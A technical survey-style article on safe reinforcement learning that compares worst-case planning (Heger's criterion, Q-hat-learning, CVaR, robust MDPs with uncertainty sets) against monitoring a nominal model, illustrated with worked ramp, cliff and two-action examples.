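# Worst-case planning and model monitoring in safe reinforcement learning

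## Markov decision processes and how a model of one can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a control program, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Safe reinforcement learning deals with cases where the agent's mistakes can do damage. Many of these agents plan, which means they use a model of their surroundings to predict the consequences of each action and then take the action with the best predicted consequences. Some of those predictions will be wrong, and researchers disagree about how to allow for that. Some prepare the agent for the worst case from the start, while others let it rely on the model until observations contradict it.

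### States, actions, policies and values

Both schools work with the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a distribution over starting states. The transition probability $P(s,a,s')$ is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that transition. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

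A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, from what the agent has seen so far. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return of the run is the discounted sum

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Transitions are random, so the return differs from run to run even under a fixed policy. Many authors, Grand-Clément among them, give the name "return" to the average over runs. "Expected return" is the clearer name for that average, because a question about the worst possible outcome concerns single runs. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts there.

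One of Grand-Clément's examples is small enough to solve by hand. From a starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, while action 2 has the two probabilities swapped. The good state pays 1 on leaving, the bad state pays nothing, and both lead back to the start. If the policy takes action 1 with probability $x$, the value of the starting state is

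$$v = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\bigl[xp + (1-x)(1-p)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the chance of reaching the good state on each trip, so action 1 is better when $p$ is above one half and action 2 is better when $p$ is below it.

In larger problems the best achievable values $V^*$ satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr].$$

A planner that has $P$ can use value iteration, which starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The resulting policy needs no memory or randomness, because the action that attains the maximum in each state is optimal from every starting point.

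Q-learning gets by without $P$. The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each standing for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After every real move it nudges one entry towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr],$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size. Real moves arrive with their true frequencies, so averaging over them does the work that $P$ does in the Bellman equation. With suitably shrinking step sizes the table converges to the right values with probability 1, provided that the agent goes on trying every action in every state.

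### The environment and the nominal model

The agent usually does not know the environment's true transition probabilities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call the assumption that these probabilities are precisely known restrictive and often prohibitive in practice. The planner instead uses an estimate, $\hat P$. The nominal model is the single best estimate, which the planner treats as true, and the nominal policy is the optimal policy for that model.

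The simplest way to get $\hat P$ is to calculate the fraction of times that taking action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$. In robotics, the model is more often a function fitted to data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that planning with such a model can work where the data cover the states and actions well, but warns that an accurate model is hard to learn for systems that are high-dimensional, non-linear and random. Engineers who specify the system themselves may still have to rely on estimates. Suilen and colleagues point out that the number of states can be too large for anyone to build the full model, and that verification tools then estimate probabilities by sampling, which introduces statistical error.

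Sampling error can hide rare events that matter for safety. A robot that slips on a ramp one time in fifty has about a 13% chance of completing a hundred trials without slipping. If it does, a model estimated from those trial counts will give slipping a probability of zero.

An error in $\hat P$ can lead the planner to choose a worse action and overestimate its return. In the two-action example with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the model has $p = 0.55$ but the true value is 0.45. The planner picks action 1, with a predicted return of about 2.61. The actual return is 2.13 on average, while action 2 would have given 2.61. If the model has $p = 0.9$ and the true value is 0.1, the predicted return is 4.26 and the actual average is 0.47. The loss is easy to calculate here because everything depends on one probability. With several steps in a row, the return depends on products of transition probabilities,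 and Grand-Clément notes that it is then unclear whether a policy that does well under $\hat P$ will do well under other probabilities, even close ones.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) distinguishes two reasons an agent cannot be sure what will happen. Inherent uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so even a perfect model would give only probabilities. Parameter uncertainty comes from the agent not knowing those probabilities.

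The same example shows the difference between inherent and parameter uncertainty. Suppose first that $p$ is exactly one half and the agent knows it. Every trip is a gamble, and the expected return is 2.37 under any policy. This uncertainty is inherent, so data can measure it but not reduce it. Now suppose that $p$ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. The first trip is still a fifty-fifty gamble for the agent, but the environment is deterministic, so one trip reveals $p$ and removes the parameter uncertainty. An agent that acts on what it saw collects 4.29 on average.

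In practice, chance and model error occur together, and a single bad outcome does not show which was responsible. A slip on the ramp may be the one-in-fifty event that a correct model allows for, or the ramp may be icy and the model's slip probability wrong.

### Three patterns of model error

It matters a good deal where and when $\hat P$ departs from $P$. A driver with a navigation system can meet three patterns.

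The first is a model that is a little wrong everywhere. The system assumes a slightly faster car than the one on the road, so every leg of every journey takes a few per cent longer than predicted. If the error is small enough, a planner can bound the damage in advance. Let rewards be known and lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which $P$ and $\hat P$ disagree about the probability of any set of next states. One step's error then shifts the expected value of the next state by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Adding this up over all later steps, with discounting, gives a total error of at most

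$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in the predicted value of any policy that depends only on the current state. The nominal policy falls short of the best one by at most twice that, since the planner may have overrated the first and underrated the second. How useful this is depends heavily on the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the highest possible value is 100. An error of one part in ten thousand costs at most about 2, which is fine. An error of one part in a hundred gives a bound of 198, which is no guarantee at all.

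The second pattern is a model that is right in some states and wrong in others. The navigation system has every street correct except in one new housing estate. The error affects only drivers who go there, but it can leave them badly lost. This pattern can arise when the training data cover some states and not others, or when the model is too simple to fit everything. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) addresses the latter case and proposes planning with the model only where its predictions are accurate. That leaves the problems of finding out where they are accurate and planning around the gaps.

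In the third pattern, the model is right until the environment changes, just as a usual route to work is right until a bridge closes. García and Fernández mention this case alongside noisy and scarce data as a source of modelling error. But here, more data from before the change do not help and may make the planner more confident in a model that no longer holds.

The terms "accurate regime" and "inaccurate regime" describe the second and third patterns. An accurate regime is the set of states, or the stretch of time, in which the environment behaves as the model predicts, and an inaccurate regime is one in which it does not. Whether a regime is a set of states or a stretch of time depends partly on which variables the state includes. The driver's difficulty is that the state has no variable for whether the bridge is open. If it had, the closure would have been an ordinary region of states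 where the model is wrong.

*Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models* (2024) gives a concrete version of an accurate regime, called a "model precondition". This is a region of states and actions in which a planner may use a given model, and the planner rejects any step outside it. A natural way to test whether a step belongs in the region is to measure the distance between the predicted next state and the real one. But the real next state is available only after the robot acts, so the planner has to estimate that distance. A regime boundary that the agent draws in advance is therefore also a prediction and can be wrong.

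### Harm during learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an agent mainly by the policy it ends up with. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning more broadly, as learning policies that maximize expected return in problems where performance or safety matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Including the learning process makes the problem much harder. Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and for a helicopter some of those combinations end in a crash. A crash in a simulator does no damage. But if a real machine acts at random one step in ten, and one random action in ten is fatal, it has a 63% chance of destroying itself within a hundred steps.

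*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) attributes the special safety problems of reinforcement learning to trial and error in unknown states. Some of these states are traps, from which no later policy can recover. García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid every undesirable situation without some knowledge from outside its own experience, because an agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it bad.

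A model can supply that outside knowledge, which is why its errors matter so much here. An agent that relies on the model to avoid traps may discover an error about a trap only by falling into it.

The two approaches to handling a wrong model are worst-case planning and monitoring. Worst-case planning chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return, either over the possible outcomes or over an uncertainty set, which contains all the transition probabilities the planner regards as possible. With monitoring, the agent follows the nominal policy as long as the observed transitions agree with the model, and changes its behaviour when they stop agreeing. The runtime test of this agreement is called a model monitor. *Learning Skills to Patch Plans Based on Inaccurate Models* (2020) describes a simple case of monitoring, in which a robot stops following its plan in the states where the model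 fails and switches to a separately learned skill.

### Regret

The two can be compared by their regret, which is the return each loses relative to a stated reference policy. The usual reference, according to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the optimal policy for the true MDP, which the agent would have chosen if it had known the environment from the start. When the environment changes over time, no single policy may be a suitable reference, so "dynamic regret" compares the agent with a sequence of policies, each optimal at its own time.

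Worst-case regret is easy to confuse with worst-case return, but the two can favor different policies. For example, a bold policy might earn 10 under one candidate model and 1 under another, while a cautious policy earns 2 under both. The cautious policy has the higher worst-case return, 2 against 1, but the bold policy has the smaller worst-case regret, 1 against 8. Murphy calls the policy that minimizes the largest regret "minimax optimal", which here is the bold policy. In the literature on worst-case planning, a minimax policy is the one with the highest worst-case return, which here is the cautious policy.

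For safety the starting point of the comparison matters as much as the reference policy. Murphy offers a version that compares the two policies from the same initial state. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) uses a definition that is standard for discounted problems and works differently:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl(V^*(s_n) - \text{expected discounted reward of the learner from step } n \text{ on}\Bigr).$$

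Here $s_n$ is the state the learner has actually reached. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a trap, and nothing afterwards. The optimal policy also earns nothing inside the trap, so $V^*(s_n)$ is zero there and the regret stops growing. Only the steps up to the fall contribute, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ they add up to less than 10, however long the run. If the agent falls at step 50 of a thousand, its loss is about 950 when both policies are compared from the initial state using undiscounted reward.

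## Judging a policy by its worst possible outcome

An agent can come to harm by chance even when its model is exactly correct. The robot on the ramp, for example, still slips one time in fifty. One kind of worst-case planning takes the model as given and guards only against this inherent uncertainty.

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, complained that most of the field ranked policies by expected value without asking whether that was wise. He thought it could be "treacherous", and proposed the worst-case criterion as an alternative. García and Fernández write it as

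$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in \Omega^{\pi}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,w}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Bigr],$$

where $\Omega^{\pi}$ is the set of trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, that can occur under the policy $\pi$. (The expectation matters only if the rewards are random even once the trajectory is fixed. Otherwise the bracket is just the return of a single run.) For each policy, the planner finds the unluckiest run that could happen, and then it picks the policy whose unluckiest run is best. The probability of a run plays no part, except that impossible runs do not count.

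Heger illustrated the difference with a problem of three states and two policies. The first policy has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$, but its return can be as low as $44+2\gamma$. The second policy always returns $310+2\gamma$. A planner that maximizes expected return chooses the first policy, although switching to the second would raise the worst-case return by 266 and lower the expected return by only 1.

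Most people would accept that trade, but the example makes the criterion look slightly better than it is. If the second policy instead had a guaranteed return of $45+2\gamma$, the criterion would still rank it higher, even though its average return would be 266 lower and its worst case only 1 better.

### Outcomes that no probability makes acceptable

The best argument for the worst-case criterion is that some outcomes are unacceptable however unlikely. A planner that maximizes expected return cannot represent this with a finite penalty. If a disaster has penalty $C$ and probability $p$, the planner will accept the risk whenever the gain exceeds $pC$, and any positive gain does so when $p$ is small enough.

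Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to count an explosion as lost yield when lives are at stake. They also object that a designer who simply sets a large penalty does not learn how likely an explosion is under the resulting policy.

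However, this argument only supports banning certain outcomes, which is weaker than ranking every policy by its worst return. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the modern form of such a ban. The agent maximizes expected return subject to a constraint that must hold with probability one, either on the total safety cost of a run or on the cost at every step. The designer decides which outcomes are unacceptable, and the agent may take any risk that cannot lead to one of them. In Heger's example, a rule that the return must never fall below 300 leaves only the second policy. A rule that it must never fall below 40 permits both, and the agent chooses the first because its average return is higher.

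A ban on dangerous states can also be impossible to satisfy. Geibel and Wysotzki hold that an agent cannot in general avoid such states completely. They therefore define risk as the probability of ever entering one, and maximize expected return while keeping that risk below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is zero, there may be no policy that meets it.

### Q̂-learning

Heger gave dynamic programming algorithms for the worst-case criterion and a counterpart to Q-learning called Q̂-learning (pronounced "Q-hat"). The values they aim at satisfy a changed Bellman equation, in which the lowest possible result replaces the average over next states:

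$$\hat Q^*(s,a) = \min_{s':\,P(s,a,s')>0}\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q^*(s',a')\bigr].$$

The maximum is over the agent's next action, and the minimum is over that action's possible outcomes, as if an opponent picked the outcome of every move.

Q̂-learning finds these values without a model. After each move the agent updates one entry in its table:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\bigl(\hat Q(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\bigr).$$

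Suppose crossing the ramp gives a reward of 10, slipping gives −50, and a detour always gives 5. Each of these ends the run. The agent starts with every entry in its value table at 100, higher than any return it could get.

On the first safe crossing, the agent compares 100 with 10 and keeps 10. Further safe crossings change nothing. When the robot slips, the entry drops to −50, and it stays there even if a later crossing is safe, because the agent keeps the lower of −50 and 10. The agent will now always prefer the detour. Q-learning would average the same experiences, settle near $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 50 = 8.8$, and keep using the ramp.

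The entries can only fall, because each new entry is the smaller of the old entry and the number the agent compares it with. If every entry starts at or above its true worst-case value, the numbers it is compared with are also at or above that value, so the entries fall to the right values and stop there. Like Q-learning, the method requires the agent to keep trying every action, but it does not average outcomes, so seeing an outcome once has the same effect as seeing it a thousand times.

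That also makes errors permanent. An entry stays too low if it starts too low or if a faulty sensor reading pushes it down. Even if someone repairs the ramp, the entry remains at −50. Q̂-learning also does not protect the robot while it learns, whereas a planner with a correct model can apply the same criterion before the first move.

### Gaskett's cliff

In 2003 Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a stochastic cliff world, a grid where an agent has to get past a drop to reach a goal and may fall by accident. Law (2005) reports in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that when the agent always took the highest-valued action, it learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square.

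A simple example with made-up numbers shows why the worst-case criterion can favour jumping at once over walking to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall adds −100, and there is no discounting. The walk takes ten steps, and at each one there is a 1% chance that a gust blows the agent over. An agent that walks has about a 90% chance of arriving unharmed and an expected return of about −19. Its worst return is −110, which it gets if it falls on the tenth step, while jumping at once gives −101. Because a fall is possible, the criterion judges the walk as if the fall were certain, so jumping scores better because it takes fewer steps.

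Gaskett got a different result when the agent sometimes acted at random to explore. The agent then found a path that ran very close to the edge. The maximum over next actions in the update would explain this, because it assumes that the agent will choose well from the next step on. An agent can therefore be extremely pessimistic about the wind and still ignore the danger of its own random steps.

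Geibel and Wysotzki found a related problem in their own grid world, where every policy has the same worst outcome. The criterion therefore ranks a policy that heads for the goal and one that heads for the danger equally.

Gaskett concluded that this degree of pessimism suits little besides adversarial games, where an opponent really does choose the worst move. Mihatsch and Neuneier had objected more broadly in 2002 that the criterion is too restrictive, because severe but extremely rare events, which may never occur, can determine the whole policy. García and Fernández endorse this objection. Both objections seem right when no policy can rule out disaster. They are weaker when a safe route exists, as in Heger's example, because the criterion finds it. The remaining question is how much return the agent gives up by taking that route.

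### Softer versions

Heger himself proposed a less severe criterion, the α-value, in the same year. It ignores bad returns that are rarer than a chosen probability α. Formally, it is the highest threshold that the return $R$ falls short of with probability less than α:

$$\hat m_\alpha = \sup\{\,m : \Pr(R < m) < \alpha\,\}.$$

One trip over the ramp has a 2% chance of a slip, and its α-value is −50 at α = 0.01 and 10 at α = 0.05. At α = 0.05, the possible slip doesn't affect the value, and the planner chooses the ramp over the detour.

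The probability applies to the return of a whole run, so risks can build up past the threshold. If a run consists of ten crossings and continues after a slip, the chance of at least one slip is about 18%, and the α-value at α = 0.05 no longer ignores it. A worse problem is that the α-value doesn't reflect how bad the ignored outcomes are. If a slip cost 5,000 instead of 50, the α-value of a single crossing at α = 0.05 would still be 10, which is unsatisfactory for anyone who accepts the argument about unacceptable outcomes.

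A later measure, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), accounts for severity by averaging the worst share of outcomes. For one crossing, the worst 5% is the 2% that are slips plus 3% that are safe, which gives $(0.02 \times (-50) + 0.03 \times 10)/0.05 = -14$. If a slip scores −5,000 instead of −50, the CVaR is −1,994. In 2021 Yang, Simão and colleagues used CVaR as the safety measure in an algorithm they called Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic. The name is a little misleading, since the algorithm limits the average of the worst outcomes, not the single worst one.

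Risk-sensitive control with exponential utility, which Geibel and Wysotzki also discuss, lets the designer choose an objective between the average and the worst case. The agent maximizes $\frac{1}{b}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{bR}]$, where $b$ is negative. On the original ramp, this value is 8.4 at $b=-0.01$, −12 at $b=-0.1$ and −46 at $b=-1$, moving from near the average return of 8.8 towards the worst return of −50. The probability of slipping still affects the value for any finite $b$.

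Gaskett's own remedy was β-pessimistic Q-learning, whose update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Bigl[r + \gamma\bigl((1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr) - Q(s,a)\Bigr].$$

Here η is the step size and β lies between 0 and 1. García and Fernández omit the final $-Q(s,a)$ from the formula, but β = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning only with that term. Law traces the idea to the Hurwicz criterion from decision theory, which scores an action by a weighted mix of its best and worst outcomes.

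However, Gaskett's formula takes the minimum over the agent's next actions, while Hurwicz's takes it over outcomes. The β-pessimistic agent therefore allows for bad choices it might make later, but still averages over chance outcomes. Setting β = 1 does not give Heger's criterion, although Law says it gives the minimax algorithm, as do García and Fernández. On the ramp, every move ends the run, so there is no next action to take the minimum over, and the value of crossing is 8.8 for any β. Under Heger's criterion, the value is −50.

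In the reported results, Gaskett's agent at β = 0.5 was as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, although it sometimes reached the goal, which the Q̂-learning agent never did. The formula suggests why giving half the weight to the worst case has such a large effect. Suppose the cliff example has no wind, and the agent can either walk on or jump at each square. One step from the goal, walking is worth −1. Two steps away it is worth −52, because half the weight goes to the possibility that the agent will jump next time. At three steps it is worth −77.5, and at seven it is worth −101.4, which is worse than jumping at once. The agent would therefore jump at seven steps, even though it has no chance of falling by accident.

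### Why a more accurate model may not help

More accurate probabilities usually help a planner that maximizes expected return, but they help a worst-case planner only if they show that some outcome is impossible. If engineers measure the ramp more carefully and find that the robot slips one time in five thousand, the worst return of crossing is still −50.

The two-action example from the previous section shows how abruptly the worst return can change. If action 1 reaches the good state with probability 0.9999, its expected return at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 4.74. Its worst return is 0, because it could fail to reach the good state on every attempt. Action 2, which almost never reaches the good state, has the same worst return. If action 1 reaches the good state with probability exactly 1, its worst return rises to 4.74.

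The worst case therefore depends on whether an outcome's probability is tiny or zero, which data cannot settle. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event, an agent needs about three million trials, and no number of trials proves that an event cannot happen. In 2026, Mortensen and Talebi characterized exactly which risk criteria an agent can learn reliably from samples, within a family that includes CVaR applied step by step. The difficulty with the pure worst case is clear without a theorem, because for any sample size, an outcome can be too rare to be likely to appear.

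Another kind of knowledge can rule out an outcome. For example, if someone builds a strong enough railing along the cliff, the worst possible return from walking rises from −110 to −10, and the agent heads for the goal.

How the planner builds its model can matter more than how accurate the model is. With a model built from raw counts, new data can only add possible outcomes, so the worst case can only get worse. If the robot happens to cross the ramp a hundred times without slipping, the model still gives a slip zero probability, and the worst-case planner sends the robot up the ramp just as the nominal planner does. A model with Gaussian noise has the opposite fault. It gives every next state some positive probability, so the worst case is always the worst state in the entire state space.

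## Robust Markov decision processes and the worst model in a set

Heger's criterion ignores how likely each outcome is, so better data rarely help it. Another kind of worst-case planning averages over outcomes according to their probabilities and is pessimistic only about unknown transition probabilities. Such a planner can accept a ramp on which the robot is estimated to slip one time in fifty, but it allows for the possibility that the true rate is one in ten.

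Satia and Lave worked on this problem in 1973, but the current theory starts with two papers from 2005, Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both aim to protect a policy against errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui also showed that planning for the worst model in a well-chosen set takes little more computing than planning for a single model. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, published in November 2026, collect the main results since then.

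### The uncertainty set

Let $\mathcal P$ be the uncertainty set, and let $R(\pi,P)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when $P$ is the true model. The robust MDP problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ R(\pi,P).$$

The solution to a robust Markov decision process is the minimax policy. The worst model can differ between policies. Most authors describe this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an opponent called "nature" picks the model. "Nature" is a name for the minimization and does not imply that the world is hostile.

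The size of the set determines how cautious the plan is. With only one model in the set, the problem is nominal planning. If the set contains every distribution over the possible next states, nature can make the worst next state certain, and the problem becomes Heger's. Useful sets lie between these extremes.

### One update by hand

Suppose nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, from a set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. The best worst-case values then satisfy the robust Bellman equation,

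$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum over $p$. Value iteration still works, and each pass still multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

The simplest sets give an interval for each probability. Take the ramp again, with the detour still worth 5. This time the robot may also roll back to the start, earn nothing and have to choose again. Engineers supply these intervals:

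| Outcome | Reward | Nominal probability | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses | 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Rolls back | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Slips | −50 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.08 |

To find the worst case, the planner first gives every outcome its lowest allowed probability. These probabilities sum to 0.78, which leaves 0.22 to distribute. Slipping, the worst outcome, gets 0.07 more, the most its interval allows. Rolling back, the next worst, gets 0.13 more, and the remaining 0.02 goes to crossing.

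Value iteration starts from $V=0$, with $\gamma=0.9$. On the first pass, the ramp is worth $0.77\times10-0.08\times50=3.7$ and the detour is worth 5, so the starting state's new value is 5. On the second pass, rolling back is worth $0.9\times5=4.5$, which raises the ramp's value to 4.375. The detour is still worth more, so the value stays at 5 and the iteration has converged. A nominal planner would value the ramp at 8.62 and take it, but under the worst model in the set that policy is worth 4.28.

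In larger problems the planner has to sort the outcomes again on every pass, because their order can change as the values change.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation minimizes separately for every state and action. This is correct only if nature may combine those separate choices freely. A set with this property is (s,a)-rectangular, which means that it is a Cartesian product of one set per state and action:

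$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}.$$

The weaker property of s-rectangularity, which Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem studied in 2013, requires only that the set of models be a product over states, $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P_s$, so the transition probabilities for two actions in the same state may depend on each other.

Suilen and colleagues give an example with three unknown probabilities. The first two belong to different actions in the same state, and the third belongs to an action in another state. If each can independently take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If the second must be twice the first, the set is only s-rectangular. If the third must also equal the first, the set is not rectangular.

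The following example shows why dynamic programming needs this property. A robot must cross two bridges in one day, and the wind blows from the east all day or from the west all day. An east wind adds a cost of 10 at the first bridge and nothing at the second, while a west wind does the reverse, so the total cost is 10 either way. But a planner working backwards would assume the worst wind at each bridge separately, west at the second and east at the first, and get a total of 20, which is impossible because the wind doesn't change during the day.

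Grand-Clément proves that, for a compact set of models, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set's convex hull (the set together with all mixtures of its members) is s-rectangular. A planner can always enlarge a set until it is rectangular, but the larger set makes the policy more cautious.

With an s-rectangular set, the agent may have to act at random. In the two-action example from the first section, where the actions reach the good state with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, let $p$ be anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent that always takes the same action could earn nothing, while one that tosses a coin gets an expected return of 2.37 whatever $p$ is. The robust Bellman equation for this case therefore optimizes over the probabilities of the actions:

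$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Flipping a coin helps the agent only because nature must choose $p$ without seeing the result. Suilen and colleagues note that authors often leave this assumption unstated. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the assumption makes no difference, because nature can make both actions lead to the bad state, and the agent never needs to act at random.

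### Why general sets are hard

When the set of models is not rectangular, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

Grand-Clément's proof, which he adapts from Goh and colleagues, uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network of places connected by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. In the proof, an agent with no decisions to make moves around the network and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting place. The uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities that use only the existing roads and for which the probabilities of arriving at each place from all the other places also add up to 1.

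Nature lowers the agent's return by keeping it away from the start. With $N$ places, the return cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, and it reaches that value only if the agent comes back after exactly $N$ steps every time. This is possible only if the round trip exists, so calculating the worst-case return would solve the puzzle. The condition on arrivals makes the problem hard because it ties the probabilities in different states together.

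*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a nearly optimal policy can also be NP-hard for a finite set of models, even though a planner can find a policy's worst-case return by trying each model in turn. The paper also refutes the claim, made in earlier papers including one by some of the same researchers, that a simple method called projected subgradient descent always succeeds. This method repeatedly adjusts the policy to lower its cost under whichever model is currently the worst.

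Their counterexample has only three states, two actions and two models. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and always taking the first has a worst-case cost of 0.1. But any small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so the method gets stuck there.

A planner can still find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time for some sets that link different states, such as r-rectangular sets, which Kitamura and colleagues also discuss. In these sets, the transition probabilities for every state and action are a known mixture of $r$ unknown distributions, and nature chooses each distribution separately. A single cause, such as ice, can then affect many states at once.

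### One model for good, or a new one at each visit

In the max-min objective, nature chooses one model before the first move and keeps it, but the robust Bellman equation is written as if nature chose again at every visit to a state. Suilen and colleagues call the first case static uncertainty and the second dynamic uncertainty.

For rectangular sets, the worst case is the same whether nature chooses one model permanently or can change its choice between visits to a state, as long as the agent's policy depends only on the current state. With the agent's policy fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the transition probabilities in the set and its reward is the agent's loss. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang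 and Atia, 2026) extends earlier work showing that the same holds for the long-run average reward per step. Even if nature can use the whole history and choose at random, fixed models can do as much damage or come arbitrarily close.

The two can differ when the agent learns as it acts. Suppose that in the two-action example $p$ is either 0 or 1. If nature must fix $p$ at the start, the agent learns its value from the first trip, so by choosing its first action with a coin toss it can guarantee an expected return of 4.29, the same figure as in the first section. If nature can switch $p$ before every trip, earlier trips don't help the agent predict the next one, and the best expected return it can guarantee is 2.37.

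Now let $p$ be any number from 0 to 1 that stays fixed over time. The guarantee is again only 2.37, because nature can choose $p = 1/2$, which leaves nothing useful to learn. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, for every compact, convex, s-rectangular set, a policy that depends only on the current state achieves the best possible guarantee. Learning may still help the agent when the true model is better than the worst one, but it doesn't improve the guarantee, so a planner that ranks policies by this guarantee assigns no value to monitoring.

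### Building the set from data

A common way to build the set is to include, for each state and action, every distribution within some distance of the observed next-state frequencies $\hat p$. The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute differences, $\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|$. Total variation distance is half of that, and equals the largest difference between $p$ and $\hat p$ in the probability of any set of next states.

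The radius should depend on the number of observations. Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that after $n$ independent observations of an action with $k$ possible next states, the true distribution lies within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{2^k-2}{\delta}}$$

of the observed frequencies in $L_1$ distance, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose the robot has tried the ramp a hundred times, and the results match the nominal probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. With three outcomes and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.31. The worst distribution moves half of that amount, 0.155, from the best outcome to the worst. Slipping then has a probability of 17.5%, the ramp is worth about −0.9 and the planner takes the detour.

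The radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the robot keeps recording the same frequencies, the robust planner switches to the ramp after about 760 attempts, while a planner using Heger's criterion would never switch.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a set with a different shape:

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\ \le\ \rho.$$

The planner can usually find the worst distribution in a KL set by multiplying each observed frequency $\hat p(s')$ by $e^{-\beta u(s')}$, where $u(s')$ is the value of outcome $s'$, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. It only has to search for the $\beta$ that puts the distribution on the edge of the set.

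For a hundred attempts and three outcomes, the usual large-sample approximation gives a KL radius of $\rho=0.03$ at 95% confidence. The highest slip probability is then about 6%, which makes the ramp worth 5.9, so the robot takes it. The same data at the same nominal confidence therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on how the designer measures distance. The $L_1$ formula is looser than it needs to be here, but the approximation behind the KL radius may be unreliable with only two observed slips.

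The choice of set matters even more for events that have never been observed. If the robot gets through a hundred attempts without a slip, the KL set contains no distribution that allows one, because the divergence would be infinite. The planner then ignores slipping, just as a nominal planner would. The $L_1$ set still allows slip probabilities up to 15%, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 3%. Reversing $p$ and $\hat p$ in the KL divergence also allows unseen outcomes. A designer who worries about rare disasters should check whether a set allows unseen outcomes before choosing it.

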